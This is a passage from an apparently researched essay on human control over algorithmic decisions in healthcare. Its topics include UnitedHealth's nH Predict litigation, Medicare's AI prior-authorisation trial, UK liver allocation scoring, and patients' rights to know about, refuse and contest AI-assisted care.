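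UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process that involves people in each decision. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help decide when to check whether the patient still qualifies. The coordinator can extend coverage but cannot end it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician who reviews the records. Only medical directors may deny coverage. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth.

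Even on this account, the prediction affects when someone asks whether care should end. A patient who heals more slowly than the database suggests will face that question long before being ready to go home. This does little harm if the medical director judges each case well. But HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, coordinators had a reason to refer patients on the predicted date whatever their condition. The treating doctor can send records and argue against ending care, but does not make the decision.

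No court has decided whether the algorithm replaced the doctors, and UnitedHealth denies that it did. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken's side appealed and that it did not cover his later care, but it denies the central allegations. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. That question is narrower than whether Lokken needed more care, and a physician's hasty signature might be enough to keep the promise.

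In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to supplant physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The court did not yet decide what role the program actually played in denials. It also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, which could also explain the increase.

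The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to represent all affected members, with the case ready for trial in December 2027. In September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others, so the trial may slip further.

### Who appeals, and who wins

The lawsuit claims that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. Social media posts about the case often report this as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. But the figure covers only appealed denials, and people probably appeal the ones they have the best chance of overturning, so the error rate across all denials may be lower.

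The best independent figures come from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. A companion report covered two other kinds of care, and HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* give its figures.

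| Requested admission | Insurers denied | Patients or providers appealed | Insurers reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% of denials | 95% of appeals |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% of denials | 43% of appeals |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% of denials | 36% of appeals |

Out of 1,000 requests for a skilled nursing facility, insurers would deny 120. Patients would appeal about 22 of those and win about 21, and the other 98 denials would stand without further review. If half of the 98 were wrong, 49 patients would lose care they were entitled to, more than twice the number who would recover it by appealing. The inspector general could not tell from the data how many denials were improper.

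Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials for requests that naviHealth handled. These were requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the nH Predict algorithm for those in May 2023. If that is true, physicians issued nearly all of the reversed denials without its help, and requiring a doctor to make each denial does not ensure that the denials are sound. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) notes that the first request may have lacked the required documents, which could explain some of the reversals.

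KFF counted 4.1 million denials by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 across all types of care. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Appeals also take time that a patient just out of surgery may not have. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that decisions on admission to a skilled nursing facility took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. The patient usually waits in hospital, where each extra day brings some risk of infection and falls.

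A patient whose coverage ends during a stay has a different route. The facility gives notice, normally at least two days ahead, and the patient can ask an independent organisation under contract to Medicare for a fast review. Winning extends coverage, but the insurer can issue another notice soon afterwards. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing-home association who had helped residents appeal up to 12 times, "winning every time". According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that the company approves appeals that reach a late stage so that no patient can complete the process and go to court.

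### Medicare's trial of AI reviewers

Since January 2026, some patients in traditional Medicare have also needed approval for a short list of services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The requirement is part of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial in six states. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* names the six private companies, one per state, that use AI to check requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

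There is a reasonable case for letting someone other than the treating doctor decide. Medicare pays doctors for each service, and its average spending per skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, an increase that wound care alone can hardly explain. Letting doctors overrule the reviewer would remove that check where they have a financial interest in the decision.

The reviewing companies also have a financial interest in their decisions. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that Medicare pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims and penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalty for high appeal rates has less effect if few people appeal, and patients and doctors appealed only 6.4% of denials under traditional Medicare's older approval schemes in 2022.

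A doctor may treat the patient without requesting approval first, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The patient may end up with the bill. The article cites an estimate that reviewers in Texas approved 62% of requests on the first try, and an Ohio urology executive who said decisions took two weeks instead of the intended 72 hours. Chris McMullen, a spine doctor in Seattle, says in Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that he and his colleagues face "blanket denials" and see patients waiting in pain. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove ten hours over two trips for a single back injection.

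These complaints come from people with reason to be angry, but there is some independent evidence that the scheme changed care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study comparing the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may come from doctors who no longer bother to request approval, and their patients would not appear in any count of denials.

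TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months Medicare officials had asked at least four of the six companies for information or for plans to correct problems. The report is based on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing.

### Whether a quick signature satisfies the law

Several US states now regulate how insurers use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on group data, which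 would rule out ending a stay just because similar patients had gone home by then.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation.

The lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, provides an extreme test. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Nobody can consider a patient's history in a second, so a denial of necessary care signed that way would break both laws. (The Cigna case is still at an early stage. The plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent three million members, reports Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, and the court's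 *Minute Order* (2026) from April allowed written arguments on that question until late February 2027.)

A two-minute review is harder to judge. Suppose a physician reads the software's summary and suggested reason for denial, glances at the latest therapy notes and agrees. In California she could say that she considered the patient's history, although the software chose which parts she saw. In Arizona she could point to the therapy notes as proof that she did not rely solely on the software. Neither state's law sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Even a sincere reviewer could be subject to automation bias, as were the radiologists who had far longer with each scan.

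A regulator could learn more about how reviewers reach their decisions by requiring insurers to record how long each review took, which documents the reviewer opened and how often they departed from the software's suggestion. Publishing each reviewer's reversal rate would also help, though it would miss the denials that nobody appeals.

Neither law would have helped Gene Lokken, even if he had lived in California or Arizona, because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves. Federal guidance from February 2024 does cover his situation, and it allows insurers to use software to predict the length of a stay but not to end coverage on the prediction alone. Both sides in the UnitedHealth case accept that a physician should have decided, so they are mostly arguing about what happened.

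### A score for donated livers

Insurers could in principle approve every justified request, but a transplant service cannot give a liver to everyone who needs one. NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for liver allocation in March 2018. Previously, a donated liver usually went to the local transplant centre, whose doctors chose the recipient. The new scheme gave priority to the most urgent cases. For most livers from donors who had died by brain-death criteria, a computer then ranked other adults across the country, and the centre treating the top-ranked patient received the offer.

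The surgeon could decline an offered liver, perhaps because it was too large or the patient had an infection. The liver then went to the next person on the list, regardless of who was treating them. Surgeons could choose the recipient only for livers outside the ranking, mainly those from donors whose hearts had stopped.

The ranking used a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the number of days a patient could expect to live over the next five years with this liver, minus the number without a transplant. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) applied the score to data based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The younger and older groups were equally ill by the standard measures.

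| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive within five years, without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive within five years, with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients scored nearly twice as high as younger ones. Some could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to reach that score.

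The five-year limit explains much of this. Most people of any age survive five years after a liver transplant, so the second row barely differs between the groups, and the score depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a transplant and 2.4 without, and a 65-year-old would live 12 years with one and 0.7 without. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27.6 years and the older one 11.3. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2.6 years and the older one 4.3.

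Need is a respectable reason to put the older patient first, since someone who can wait two years may get a later liver. Attia and colleagues also report that after the scheme began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across age groups. But they question whether the predictions are accurate, because the data had limited follow-up and came from a selected group of patients. A younger patient who survives the wait may also get sicker during it. Equal death rates also do not reflect the years of life lost with each death.

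### Why surgeons get no override

Suppose a liver specialist is convinced that her 30-year-old patient is deteriorating in a way the allocation score does not reflect. Letting her move him up the transplant list would take the liver from another patient, whose own doctor might be just as convinced. Doctors owe their loyalty to their own patients, so if every centre could override the score, livers would tend to go to patients with the most insistent doctors. Reversing an insurance denial does not take treatment from another identifiable patient, so the case for overruling the treating doctor is much weaker there.

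A fixed rule also protects patients without money or publicity. In 2013 the parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old American with cystic fibrosis, campaigned and sued over a rule that put children under 12 behind older patients for adult lungs. A federal judge suspended the rule for her, and she received a transplant within days. Another patient on the list presumably waited longer. But the family's objection to the rule was serious, and the body running US transplant allocation then let doctors of other young children apply to a review board for higher priority. If outsiders had been unable to challenge the rule, that change might have come later or not at all.

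Allocation rules do not stop doctors from trying to influence who gets an organ, because doctors supply the data the rules use. In 2012, investigators in Germany found that doctors at several transplant centres had falsified records to raise their patients' priority for a liver, for example by reporting dialysis that had never taken place. When doctors could no longer override the allocation, some manipulated the data instead, which fewer people were checking.

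Doctors' mistakes vary, but a formula that undervalues younger patients does so for every younger patient in the country. A published formula's mistakes are easier to find, though. Attia and colleagues could run patients of different ages through the score and compare the results, which nobody could have done with the private judgements of the surgeons who chose recipients before 2018.

As a compromise, the American liver allocation system lets a doctor ask a national board of transplant specialists to raise a patient's score when it understates the patient's need. The board replaced regional panels in 2019 because approval rates differed between regions. The treating doctor can bring up facts the formula ignores, but the board, which has to consider everyone else on the list, makes the decision.

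### Control over the rule

Nobody with authority over the UK liver scheme decided a particular 30-year-old's case, but a committee could have changed the five-year limit. Whether that counts as meaningful control over his case depends on whether the committee could respond to the relevant facts before he was harmed. Revising the formula after two years of study helps later patients, much as retraining software after an error does, but calling it control over his treatment would stretch the term. A clinician who programs a defibrillator also sets a rule in advance, but she sets it for one patient she has examined and can change it at the next appointment.

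An appeal can extend human control over a rule to some control over an individual case, if it comes early enough. A surgeon cannot usefully contest the offer of a particular liver, because it must be transplanted within hours, but she could ask a panel to correct a patient's score weeks before a suitable liver becomes available. Timing also matters in insurance. An appeal over admission to a nursing facility takes six days on average while the patient is still in hospital, where staff can care for them. If a frail patient has already gone home, a successful appeal may come too late to prevent a fall.

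People who can appeal also need to know how the decision was made. Doctors and researchers could read how the liver score worked, and some showed how it affected younger patients. The March order in the UnitedHealth case let the plaintiffs see how the company developed and used nH Predict, but allowed the company to withhold the program's data, rules and source code. A family that believes the program misjudged their father can contest the physician's denial but cannot test the prediction that helped decide when the physician reviewed his case.

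## What patients can refuse, contest or stop

A family can appeal against an insurer's denial, but hospital patients often have nothing to appeal against because nobody has told them that software influenced their care. Patients need four separate powers to have some control of their own, and they can hold one without the others. For instance, someone with an implanted defibrillator may know exactly what it does and still be unable to stop a shock.

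| Power | What it rests on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI is involved | Informed consent, and disclosure laws in some places | Nobody tells the patient, or the notice does not explain what the AI does |
| Refusing AI | Autonomy, privacy and control over one's own body | No reasonable alternative exists |
| Getting a human review | Protection from harm and, in the EU, data protection law | The reviewer defers to the software or arrives too late |
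| Stopping a treatment under way | The right to withdraw consent | The patient is unconscious, or stopping does not undo the effect |

### Knowing that AI is involved

Doctors have to give patients the information they need to make a choice, such as a treatment's risks and alternatives. It is unsettled whether they must also disclose the use of AI. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, finds it unclear whether European law obliges doctors to disclose AI at every step of a decision. Confidentiality rules let a treating team discuss a patient without telling her, and a hospital might argue that the software is in effect part of the team.

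Patients told about every use of AI would have trouble picking out the important ones. Rose and Shapiro, whose framework Kusterbeck describes, distinguish uses of AI that need formal consent from those that need only a notice and those that need neither. Holm (2024), a bioethicist, argues that patients should at least know when AI was involved in anything that affects their clinical management, and how. Yu also wants the notice to describe what the AI does in that patient's care. For example, "software decides which scans our radiologists read first" is more useful to a patient than "we use AI to improve our service" because it gives her something specific to ask about.

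Some American states legally require disclosure of AI use to patients. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to messages about a patient's clinical information written by generative AI. The clinic must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A patient may therefore never learn that AI wrote a letter about her test results if her doctor skimmed it first. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to tell their patients about the AI, however carefully they have checked its work.

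Neither law lets patients insist on care without AI. A Texan who objects can look for another doctor, but that is harder in a county with one clinic than in Houston.

### The case for refusing AI

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the best-known argument for a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They argue that physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems may be biased and their reasoning is hard to inspect, and that patients may have rational worries about how the spread of AI will affect society and should be free to act on them.

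In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) restate the right and limit it to the act of diagnosing or planning treatment. A patient could insist that physicians decide what her scan means, but not that the scanner contain no AI. They now think the right is best justified as protecting citizens as political actors.

The grounds for a right to refuse AI differ in strength. The physician's role in helping patients choose justifies keeping a doctor in the conversation, but a hospital can do that while AI reads the scans. Bias is a reason to refuse only if the doctor who takes over is less biased. The political ground would hold even if the AI were more accurate and fairer than any doctor, but someone would have to decide which worries count as rational, and a hospital that tried would soon be judging its patients' ideologies and religions. Basing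 the right on autonomy avoids this because patients would not have to justify their refusal, just as hospitals do not ask Jehovah's Witnesses to prove that their objection to blood transfusion is reasonable.

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that patients have strong claims over their bodies and health information but weaker claims over the tools their doctors use to think. Few people would say that a patient may forbid her doctor to consult a textbook, for example. Temsah and colleagues find a closer comparison for large language models (LLMs) in surgery, where patients have a recognised interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part.

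They also separate two requests that can sound alike. A patient has a strong claim when she asks the hospital to keep her record out of an outside company's system, since she is asking it only to refrain from something. Providing a complete set of AI-free services would take staff, time and equipment that other patients also need. The doctor should therefore first find out which she wants. Some patients will have specific grounds for refusing, such as belonging to a group with few members in the data used to test the model, and Temsah and colleagues regard refusal on that basis as a rational response to missing evidence.

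### A mammogram without AI

*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in the UK can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but that it is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse tissue samples already taken from them. Mammograms presumably raise the same question. The law clearly protects a woman who refuses a mammogram, but whether she can have one read without AI depends largely on how the hospital works.

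| How the hospital uses AI | What she can get by refusing | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every scan, with AI marks as an extra | The same reading with the marks hidden | Almost none |
| AI has replaced the second radiologist | A second radiologist, if the hospital still has one | Staff time, perhaps a wait |
| AI decides which scans radiologists read first | A place in the queue chosen by staff | Perhaps a later result |
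| AI helps produce the image inside the machine | A different machine, or no mammogram | A journey, or no screening |

In the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If a woman refuses AI and the hospital can offer the ordinary reading by two radiologists, her chance of having a cancer found at this visit falls by about 1.4 in 1,000. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm. An adult who understands this can reasonably accept the lower chance for the sake of her privacy or principles. If the hospital's only alternative is no mammogram, she gives up the full 6.4 in 1,000, more than four times as much, and is mainly deciding whether to be screened at all. This difference supports Yu's view that a right to refuse means something only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

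Worse care for people who refuse is therefore a real harm, but doctors already let patients accept risks larger than one in 700. However, a surgeon need not perform an operation that would be reckless without the software, just as she need not perform a futile one. An informed patient's refusal ought to justify a doctor in not using a tool, even if colleagues would normally expect her to use it. Temsah and colleagues advise recording what the patient declined and why.

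Patients who refuse AI add to radiologists' work, which can affect other patients. In a Pew Research Center survey, 26% of American adults were not open to AI analysing medical scans, even with a final human review. If the hospital in the table's second row screened 20,000 women a year, 26% of them refused AI, and each extra reading took a minute, roughly the pace in Taib's experiment, the extra work would come to about 87 hours a year. A large hospital could absorb that, but a small one that no longer employs a second radiologist could not hire somebody for 87 scattered hours and would have to send the scans elsewhere.

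The AI-free alternative can also get worse over time. The woman who refuses AI needs radiologists who still read well without it, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that clinicians may lose some skill once they work with AI every day. A hospital could keep offering AI-free readings long after its radiologists had stopped being good at them.

Temsah and colleagues say that refusal should not disadvantage patients or reduce appropriate care, but they also list slower review among the consequences a doctor should explain. These positions are compatible only if hospitals distinguish delays caused by doing the work by hand from delays imposed because staff consider the patient a nuisance.

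Ploug and Holm's right to refuse AI gives patients little help when the AI is built into the imaging machine or the system that sorts patients. A radiologist interprets the image after AI has sharpened it, so a human still makes the diagnosis, even if the sharpening erased a faint lesion. An emergency department that sorts arrivals with software could not easily run a second queue for patients who object, and in a life-threatening emergency even explaining the choice could delay treatment. In these cases, honest disclosure and good testing of the systems protect patients better than a right to refuse that nobody can carry out.

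### Contesting a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm themselves see weaknesses in the right to refuse. A patient who refuses AI can avoid a biased or mistaken result but cannot correct one. She also loses any benefit the AI offers, and as that benefit grows, more people will probably give up the right to refuse. Ploug and Holm have proposed two further rights that do not require patients to go without AI.

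The earlier proposal is a right to contest. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020), they argue that saying "I disagree" is an empty right unless the patient can find out enough to disagree effectively. They specify thirteen pieces of information under four headings:

- **Data:** which types of personal data the system used, and where they came from
- **Bias:** what data developers trained it on, who labelled the data, and what tests for bias it has had
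- **Performance:** how accurate it is and how anyone knows, which findings drove this diagnosis, what the alternatives were, and what would lead to a reconsideration
- **Division of labour:** what the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible

Whenever a clinician uses advice from AI, the hospital would have to tell the patient. The rest of this information would have to be available only if she contests the result. Nobody would have to retrace the model's calculations step by step, so the requirement would not rule out any type of AI or reduce accuracy. It would cost money, because developers would have to assemble the information and hospitals would have to train staff to explain it.

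This would work best in cases like that of the woman with endometriosis whose NarxCare score led to her discharge. Had the hospital told her which prescriptions the score had counted, she could have pointed out that some were for her pet, an error she was better placed to spot than anyone else there. The information about training data is less useful to a single patient, who can hardly judge whether a set of labelled scans was good enough, although a doctor or a patients' organisation might be able to.

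They later proposed a right to a second opinion, which another AI system could provide. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same data, so it cannot check itself, whereas a doctor can be persuaded to reconsider. A second model would also cost less than a second physician. But models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and hard cases mislead both people and machines, as the Spanish family doctors showed. If the two systems disagree, the patient still needs someone to help her choose between them.

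Ploug and Holm argue that patients should also have a right to be offered a diagnosis by AI alone when it is likely to produce a better result than one involving a human. This conflicts directly with the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule. The position is consistent, though, since a patient exercising autonomy could choose the software as easily as the doctor.

A newer list that Ploug co-wrote, described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, adds a right to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent. This would protect people who are not patients, such as someone whose social media posts a program had searched for signs of depression.

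### When a clinician signs

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A cancer diagnosis would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The test is stricter for decisions that use health data, which generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

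Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes most of today's medical AI. If a doctor considers the software's suggestion and then decides, the article does not apply. To stop organisations from avoiding the rule through token human involvement, European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

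The physicians named on Doctronic's unread renewals would fail that test if the service operated in Europe, and a doctor who examines the patient and weighs the advice would pass it. A doctor who accepts 200 suggestions in an afternoon is harder to classify. Van Kolfschooten looks for guidance in the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22. SCHUFA, a German company, gave lenders scores predicting whether people would repay loans. Although the lender made the final choice, the Court treated the score itself as a decision, partly because a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

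By analogy, a patient might argue that an AI result is the real decision if clinicians almost never depart from it. Hospitals could check their records for this, but very high agreement would be hard to interpret because it can come from either excellent software or inattentive doctors. Utah asks Legion Health for agreement of more than 99%, which a European court might take as a sign that the physicians' review was a formality.

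A clinician's involvement can therefore remove some of a patient's rights without improving her care. Once a clinician is meaningfully involved in a decision, the patient can no longer demand a human review under Article 22, even if automation bias led the clinician to miss an error. Similarly, California exempts messages that a provider has reviewed from its AI disclosure requirement. The patient still has her ordinary rights to information and to refuse treatment.

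Even where Article 22 applies, it gives patients limited protection. Van Kolfschooten notes that human review comes at the end, when a robot may already have cut or a pump may already have delivered insulin. The reviewer does not have to act on the patient's view, and a hospital might even settle her challenge automatically. Patients have no right to a human decision instead of an automated one. If a hospital relies on explicit consent, a patient can withhold it, but the GDPR does not guarantee her another route to treatment, so this right can fail, as the woman's right to refuse AI on her mammogram did. The AI Act does not fill the gap, because its right to an explanation excludes AI medical devices.

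Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would replace the article's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with something weaker. The member states' first draft compromise dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the states agreed on their joint position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February. By contrast, a proposed charter of digital patients' rights would give patients a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*.

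### Stopping a treatment under way

A competent adult can normally withdraw consent to treatment after giving it. This is easiest when patients carry out the treatment themselves. Someone who uses UpDoc can decline the insulin dose it recommends, and someone with an automatically renewed prescription can stop taking the pills. They need no one's cooperation, but they do need to know when stopping is dangerous, since suddenly stopping a blood thinner, for example, can cause a stroke.

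When a machine delivers the treatment, the patient depends on its design. An autonomous surgical robot would be an extreme case, since the patient is under anaesthetic and only the staff could intervene. Van Kolfschooten asks whether surgeons could take over, because some microsurgery may need more precision than a human hand has. Stopping such an operation halfway might be the worst option. A patient who wants any control has to exercise it beforehand, by asking what the team would do if the robot failed and declining the operation if the answer is poor.

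Some patients, such as those in adaptive brain stimulation trials, can stop the automation and keep the treatment, but no patient can undo the processing of their data. A patient can refuse the drugs in an AI's cancer treatment plan, but the system has already used her records to produce the plan.

### What people say they want

*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey that asked 5,330 American adults how they felt about AI making decisions on diagnosis or treatment. The survey found that 56% were comfortable if their doctor could change or override those decisions, but only 9% accepted AI decisions without a doctor's review.

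The answers about specific tasks suggest that the presence of a doctor mattered far more than what the doctor did.

| Who decides | Comfortable: reading images | Comfortable: choosing medication |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, but a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Respondents hardly distinguished between a doctor who uses AI to make a decision and an AI whose decision stands unless a doctor objects. The two differ a great deal in practice, because only the first requires a doctor to look at the case.

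Thompson also reports that only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule, and calls the difference from the patient figure a 20-point gap. The two figures measure different things, because one is a share of patients and the other is a share of doctors making a prediction. Still, many doctors seem to have underestimated their patients' openness to such decisions.

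Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found a similar wish for human review among 3,488 adults surveyed in June. For analysing scans, 6% were open to AI working alone and another 60% were open to it if a human did a final review. The figures were 3% and 47% for diagnosis, and 17% and 53% for prescription refills. About 70% would therefore support the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot, in which a physician checks everything, but perhaps only 17% would support the later phases.

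Wording matters a lot in these surveys. When Pew asked about AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment without mentioning review, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable, close to the reverse of Gallup's result. In an Ohio State University survey, described in SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*, the share open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, so acceptance is not simply growing with familiarity.

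Focus group patients in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out of AI themselves and to dispute or correct its recommendations. Patients who want these powers may not see a doctor's ability to override the AI as a substitute.

A doctor's power to overrule AI also protects patients less than the gap between 56% and 9% suggests. People who accept AI on that condition are relying on the doctor to catch its errors, but in the experiments on wrong advice, doctors missed from about a sixth of crude errors to more than half of subtler ones.

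Patients may still have good reasons to want a doctor involved, even one who catches none of the AI's errors. The doctor may listen, know what they care about, or have to answer for a mistake. The survey percentages don't distinguish these reasons from a belief that the doctor will notice when the AI is wrong. A survey could test that belief by telling half of its respondents how often doctors miss bad advice and then asking both halves the same question. Another reason to ask is that, in Gallup's companion survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI at work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training in it.

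## How patients and families share the decision

Many patients want a doctor involved because the right treatment can depend on what they care about. A woman with a worn-out knee, for example, can have it replaced or manage it with exercise and painkillers, and either may be right for her. In *shared decision-making*, the clinician and patient choose together, based on the medical evidence and what the patient values. The clinician first makes clear that there is a choice, then explains the options and their likely results, and finally helps the patient work out what matters most to them.

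AI can affect all three steps before the patient enters the room. If software gives the doctor a single recommendation, she may pass it on as the plan, and the patient never learns that she had a choice. If the software lists several options, its developers have decided which treatments can appear and how they are ranked. If it gives odds, they have also decided which outcome the odds describe, such as being alive in five years or being able to climb stairs. When the patient then explains what matters to her, she is choosing among options that other people have already selected and ordered.

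### Ranking treatments by survival

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and ranked them by survival. The ranking assumes that living longer matters more than any other effect of treatment, which is a value judgment even though the ranking looks like a medical finding.

Suppose treatment A gives a typical patient 14 months of life, six of them with bad side effects, and treatment B gives 12 months, one of them with bad side effects. A system that ranks by survival puts A first. But if a patient values a month with bad side effects at a fraction *w* of a good month, A is worth 8 + 6*w* good months and B is worth 11 + *w*, so B is better for anyone whose *w* is below 0.6. Ranking by survival treats *w* as 1 for everybody. Even asking each patient for her own *w* would miss some reasons, such as wanting to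 be alive for a grandchild's birth in 13 months.

McDougall objects that the value judgement is fixed, because the system applies it to every patient, and covert, because neither doctor nor patient may know about it. She fears a return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She would keep such systems but make them "value-flexible", with recommendations that respond to the patient's own goals and prompts for doctor and patient to discuss those goals.

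The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, that McDougall confuses giving evidence-based advice with making the decision, and that she overlooks how machine learning could personalise treatment. The first point is right in principle, since a doctor who sees A at the top of the list can still recommend B. But the doctor has to know that the list ranks by survival, and the order may sway her, as GPT-4's list of diagnoses swayed radiologists when its first entry was wrong. The second point is limited, because better data can improve the estimate of how long a patient will live with each treatment without showing how much those months matter to the patient.

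Another reply relies on the patient as a check. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should be "fellow workers" who question the doctor's use of software as well as telling her their preferences. A doctor who has to explain why she agrees with the computer may think harder about whether she does. This is supported by research on accountability, in which people reasoned more carefully when they knew they would have to give reasons but did not know which ones. The idea is plausible, but the article also concedes that making clinicians more accountable, or warning them about automation bias, has done little to reduce that bias. Nobody seems to have tested whether patients' questions work better, and a frightened patient in a short appointment may not ask any.

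### A decision aid that asks first

A decision aid for people considering a knee replacement partly does what McDougall wanted. Patients read about arthritis and its treatments, then rate how much lasting pain relief they want, how willing they are to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. A model trained on more than 700,000 people who had the operation then estimates the patient's chances of a worthwhile improvement and of complications. The patient and surgeon both get the report before they talk.

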